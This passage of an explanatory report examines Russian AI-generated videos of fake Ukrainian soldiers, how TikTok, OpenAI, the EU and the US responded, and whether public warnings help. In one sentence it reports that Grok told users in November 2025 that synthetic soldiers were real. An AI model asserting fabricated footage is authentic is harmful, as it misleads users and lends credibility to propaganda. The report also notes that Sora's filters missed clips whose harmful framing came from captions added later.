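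Twomey and colleagues looked for the same effects in this war. They collected 4,869 tweets from January to August 2022 that contained "deepfake" and at least one of "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". Much of the misinformation they found came from people who claimed that real media were deepfakes. Some users had lost faith in all footage from the war, and others believed world leaders were dead and had been replaced by deepfakes.

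Twomey's team wrote in The Conversation that even educational deepfakes, such as one of Putin released by the Ukrainian government, created suspicion towards real media. People also used "deepfake" for cruder fakes, such as old footage with false subtitles.

The study shows that this kind of doubt existed by 2022, but not how common it was, because everyone in the sample was already talking about deepfakes. The sample included tweets in English, German and French but not Russian or Ukrainian, so it provides little evidence about Ukrainians. The tweets also predate Sora 2 by more than three years. Fakes are now far more numerous and convincing, which could have made the doubt either more common or more justified.

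Neither the CCD's statement nor Sensity's post on the three audiences gives an example of a real video from this war that Russia has successfully dismissed as AI-made. Some of the best-documented confusion since 2025 involved fakes being mistaken for real footage, as when Grok told users in November 2025 that synthetic soldiers were real. That mistake makes fakes more believable but doesn't discredit authentic footage.

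Russia also denied real evidence before synthetic video was common. In April 2022, its Defence Ministry said the footage of dead civilians in Bucha was staged. Satellite images and witnesses contradicted the ministry, and such evidence would still be available if people stopped trusting video. To show that the soldier videos have made denial easier, the CCD would need examples of people accepting denials they would previously have rejected.

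Researchers could measure doubt about war footage directly by showing Ukrainians a mix of verified and synthetic front-line clips every few months and asking which are real. The test needs synthetic clips because viewers who have become better at spotting fakes will reject only those, while viewers who have lost trust in all footage will also reject the verified ones.

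## What has been done against the videos, and has it worked?

Since November 2025, TikTok has deleted accounts, OpenAI has closed Sora for its own reasons, and the CCD has issued many warnings. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people saw the videos before and after any of these steps. The best available evidence on whether the steps worked is that new videos kept appearing.

### Platform removals

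In November 2025, TikTok told AFP that it had deleted accounts that appeared to be behind the videos of weeping soldiers. Some had more than 300,000 likes and several million views, according to GADMO. When Euronews traced the clip of the weeping conscript to the account @fantomoko on 7 November, the account had already disappeared. It is unclear whether TikTok or the owner deleted it.

Deleting clips quickly matters because short clips tend to collect most of their views early. If a clip's daily views halved every day, deleting it after one day would prevent half of its eventual views, but deleting it after four days would prevent only about 6%. The four most popular clips on @fantomoko had at least 5.2 million views by DW's count, so they had already reached a large audience before the deletion. The deletion also left the copies on other platforms online.

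Deletion also makes research harder. GADMO points out that these anonymous accounts vanish so quickly that researchers struggle to find out where the videos came from. TikTok could reduce the problem by saving the clips and account data for researchers before it deletes an account.

New videos appeared within weeks. On 19 December, RBC-Ukraine reported that the CCD had warned of another wave on TikTok. According to UNN's *Holiday AI content as an influence tool*, the CCD also said that propagandists registered accounts in bulk before Christmas and New Year and filled them with festive AI videos that supposedly came from ordinary people. Once the accounts had followers, they switched to political messages. A platform that looks for new accounts with no history would miss these. But posting Christmas clips for weeks takes more work than opening an empty account, so the deletions had some effect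 if they forced propagandists to do this.

TikTok had a similar problem in 2023, when the BBC found more accounts after the company tried to shut down the network that targeted Ukraine's former defence minister. In UNN's *Ukraine has constant communication with TikTok, which promptly blocks pages*, Andriy Kovalenko, then head of the CCD, said that TikTok responded to requests but that Russia had increased its capacity to create pages fivefold since the spring. If so, TikTok could promptly delete every page the CCD reported and still host more Russian pages than before.

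Journalists at PolitiFact asked TikTok, Meta and YouTube about the accounts with fake American soldiers, and by 15 April 2026 the accounts were unavailable. TikTok said its rules prohibit misleading AI content about subjects such as active conflicts. That rule would also cover the fake Ukrainian soldiers, so the problem seems to be enforcement.

There is less evidence about the other platforms. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists YouTube channels closed over Russia-linked operations, including 26 that criticised Armenia and four that criticised Moldova, but these closures don't concern the soldier videos. Meta said it was not always possible to label every AI-generated video, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Telegram, where some of the videos start, does not appear to have announced removing any of them.

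In July 2026, TikTok said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine, as Southern reported in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026). This approach suits the soldier videos fairly well, because a platform can detect that an account posts dozens of near-identical clips without first proving that any one of them is fake. TikTok's newer deepfake detection tool is for public figures, according to Euronews' *TikTok запускает инструмент распознавания дипфейков для публичных фигур* (2026). It might help a lawmaker, but when a video shows an invented soldier, there is no real person who could ask TikTok to look for copies of his face.

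TikTok sometimes publishes removal figures. In October 2026 it removed more than 1,000 posts about Alabuga, a Russian industrial zone whose factories make drones, and took action against 40 accounts, according to УНН's *TikTok удалил более 1000 публикаций, связанных с российской "Алабугой"* (2026). Similar figures for the soldier videos, with each clip's views at the time of removal, would show whether TikTok is removing them faster.

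### OpenAI and the end of Sora

OpenAI marked Sora 2's videos as AI-made and limited what the app would generate, according to GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). Neither measure stopped the soldier videos.

Such videos are hard to block because a request for a weeping man in uniform is harmless if the user is making a film. A filter can block images of gunshot wounds, but it can't detect a caption that somebody adds later. Sora also failed to block more obvious cases. In a test described in NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora*, it produced a fake Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would stop sponsoring the Super Bowl.

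OpenAI told AFP that it had investigated but gave no details. It has been more open about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia, and names the institute they promoted. A comparable report on Sora could include how many people made the soldier clips and which countries they worked from.

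On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to the large amount of computing power Sora used when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Misuse does not seem to have been the reason. The app and website closed on 26 April. *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) confirms that the programming interface, which let other software use the model, closed on 24 September, the date given in OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

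The Sora app's closure is still a rough test of what happens when a popular generator disappears. Clips of invented soldiers appeared on TikTok on 30 April and on Facebook on 7 May, within two weeks of the closure. Their makers may have posted clips they had already made with Sora, used its programming interface or switched to another model.

The only monthly counts are for the flag-raising videos. The Institute for the Study of War counted 8 suspected videos in June and 14 in August, but it didn't see the first one until 11 June, so the daily rate rose only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.47. There is no sign of a decline after the app closed.

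But the programming interface was open all summer, and the institute published its counts two weeks before the interface closed. The institute expected Russian sources to move to Seedance, other public models or one that the Russian government might develop. It is unknown whether they have moved since September.

Switching would be easy. Gray lists six other generators that accepted sign-ups from Britain in October, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kling. The Star reported that OpenAI had called Sora one of dozens of similar tools, many without any safeguards. The closure may have made fact-checkers' work harder, because at least half of the clips in NBC's review had a Sora logo, and clips from a generator without watermarks would lack that clue.

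Sora's closure may also destroy evidence. OpenAI says it will permanently delete the data from people's use of Sora once any final export period ends. If this includes the prompts and account details behind the soldier clips, some of the best evidence of who made them will be lost. OpenAI may keep some records for its own investigations, but its notice lists no exceptions.

Sora could return in another form. OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers and wanted to adapt the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which cites the technology publication The Information. They had not agreed whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A professional service with identifiable customers would probably be less useful to propagandists than a phone app.

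### European labelling law

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

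The delay makes little difference to the soldier videos because the disclosure duty does not clearly cover them. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. An invented soldier does not resemble an existing person. A clip of him surrendering in Pokrovsk would probably still qualify because the city is real, but a clip of him weeping in an unidentifiable vehicle is borderline. The duty also does not apply to people who make videos for private, non-professional purposes.

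The law covers foreigners whose AI-made content people use in the EU, so a Russian contractor could have a duty to label his videos, but a regulator can't fine him unless it can identify him. In a report on manipulation incidents in 2025, the EU's diplomatic service attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China and could not identify the perpetrators of the other 65%, according to Odessa Journal.

The duty on companies is more promising, since they have offices and revenue in Europe. If the marks survived uploading, platforms could label videos automatically. Propagandists could respond by using a model that isn't sold in the EU or one they can run on their own computers. If most synthetic videos had labels, viewers might also trust unlabeled ones more.

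Sanctions face the same problem of identification. Western governments quickly sanctioned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik after the full-scale invasion, but AI video campaigns offer "plausible deniability that complicates counter-influence efforts", according to Sophie Williams-Dunning's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (RUSI, 2026).

Some analysts want the EU to prepare people for manipulation as well as pursue those responsible. In *Smoke and mirrors*, Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025) argue that the EU has so far addressed threats to perception and decision-making only "tangentially". They recommend drills, education in critical thinking and specialists who can join the EU's rapid response teams. These measures might make viewers and officials harder to mislead, but they would not reduce the number of videos.

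### The loss of US monitoring bodies

The United States has closed or cut back several bodies that tracked foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which monitored foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that had taken over much of the centre's work. It also cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. The Cipher Brief complained in 2026 that no successor was in place.

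All of this happened before the November 2025 wave, so nobody can compare how the government handled these videos with and without those bodies. Their absence probably matters most for attribution, because intelligence agencies can obtain private communications that journalists see only if somebody leaks them.

The objections to replacing them are constitutional. The First Amendment prevents the government from forcing private companies to suppress lawful speech, and critics accused the old bodies of helping to censor Americans. An American who opposes aid to Ukraine and reposts a video of a fake soldier for that reason is also expressing a political opinion. The problem remains even if the message comes from another country. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda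 from abroad.

In response to these concerns, the Cipher Brief article proposes a new institution with a narrow remit. It would set standards for detecting and attributing foreign synthetic content and work with private detection companies, but it would never rule on what is true. Its mission would be to make sure platforms identify synthetic content that has been amplified and aimed at the public.

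This would avoid only some of the objections. A rule that makes platforms attach labels still regulates speech, and detection software would sometimes put those labels on authentic videos. The institution would also have to establish that a clip was foreign, which has been very difficult with the soldier videos.

### Do public warnings help?

The CCD quickly warned about the videos of fake surrenders near Pokrovsk. A prompt warning helps journalists know what to check and gives platforms a reason to look for the accounts posting the videos.

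Later warnings covered more ambiguous material. Ukrinform's *CCD warns of new wave of AI propaganda videos on social media* describes AI videos of grotesquely fat lawmakers, police officers and soldiers, which the CCD called Russian propaganda disguised as Ukrainian satire. The CCD also warned about AI videos that promote "peace at any cost" and said the accounts spreading them would be blocked, according to UNN's *AI-generated videos promoting the narrative of "peace at any cost" are spreading*.

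Ukrainians also joke about officials, and some want peace on terms their government rejects. People can check a warning that a speaker does not exist, but a warning about "peace at any cost" also condemns an opinion. The CCD should therefore give its evidence that the accounts are Russian before anyone blocks them.

Warnings can also publicize a fake. In the leaked chats about Zelensky's supposed corruption, a report to a Kremlin official highlighted the reach of articles that debunked the stories. Catena and colleagues cite the wide media coverage of Doppelganger's exposure as a sign of how far such operations reach into public debate.

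Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment gives a rough estimate of when showing a fake does more harm than good. The warning reduced reliance on the fake confession by 39.4 percentage points for people who would have seen it anyway. Judging by the group that could not hear the confession, showing it with a warning to people who would otherwise never have seen it would increase their reliance on it by 36.7 points.

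The two effects balance when about 48% of the people who see the warning would have seen the video anyway. Few soldier videos come close to that share. TikTok had 21.5 million users in Ukraine at the start of 2026, according to Detector Media, so a clip with a million views could have reached at most about 5% of them.

The calculation has the same limits as the experiment, and it leaves out the important benefit that people who see one exposed fake may recognise the next. But the calculation still gives the CCD and the press good reason to describe a fake or show a single marked frame instead of playing the whole clip, especially if the clip has only a few thousand views.

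There is less evidence about the small labels that platforms attach to videos, which are easier to overlook than the explicit warnings in such experiments. PolitiFact noticed that commenters on labelled videos of fake American soldiers did not seem to realise that the videos were fake. Comments are a biased sample, because viewers who recognise a fake may scroll past it. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such labels on videos of soldiers, although a platform could easily do so by showing the labels to a random half of viewers.

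Warnings can also damage trust in authentic videos. In the bribery experiment, the false warning made people trust the real confession less. A general message that Russia is flooding TikTok with fake Ukrainian soldiers could similarly make people doubt a real soldier who films himself complaining about a lack of ammunition, and his commander could then dismiss the complaint as a Russian fake. A warning that names a particular clip and explains what is wrong with it carries less of this risk.

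The Ukrainian government could also use TikTok more. Detector Media found that official messages urging people to join the army were virtually absent from the platform, and that emotional and manipulative videos filled the gap. Short official videos about who can be conscripted, and at what age, would help viewers recognize that the video of the weeping 23-year-old is fake, without spreading it further.
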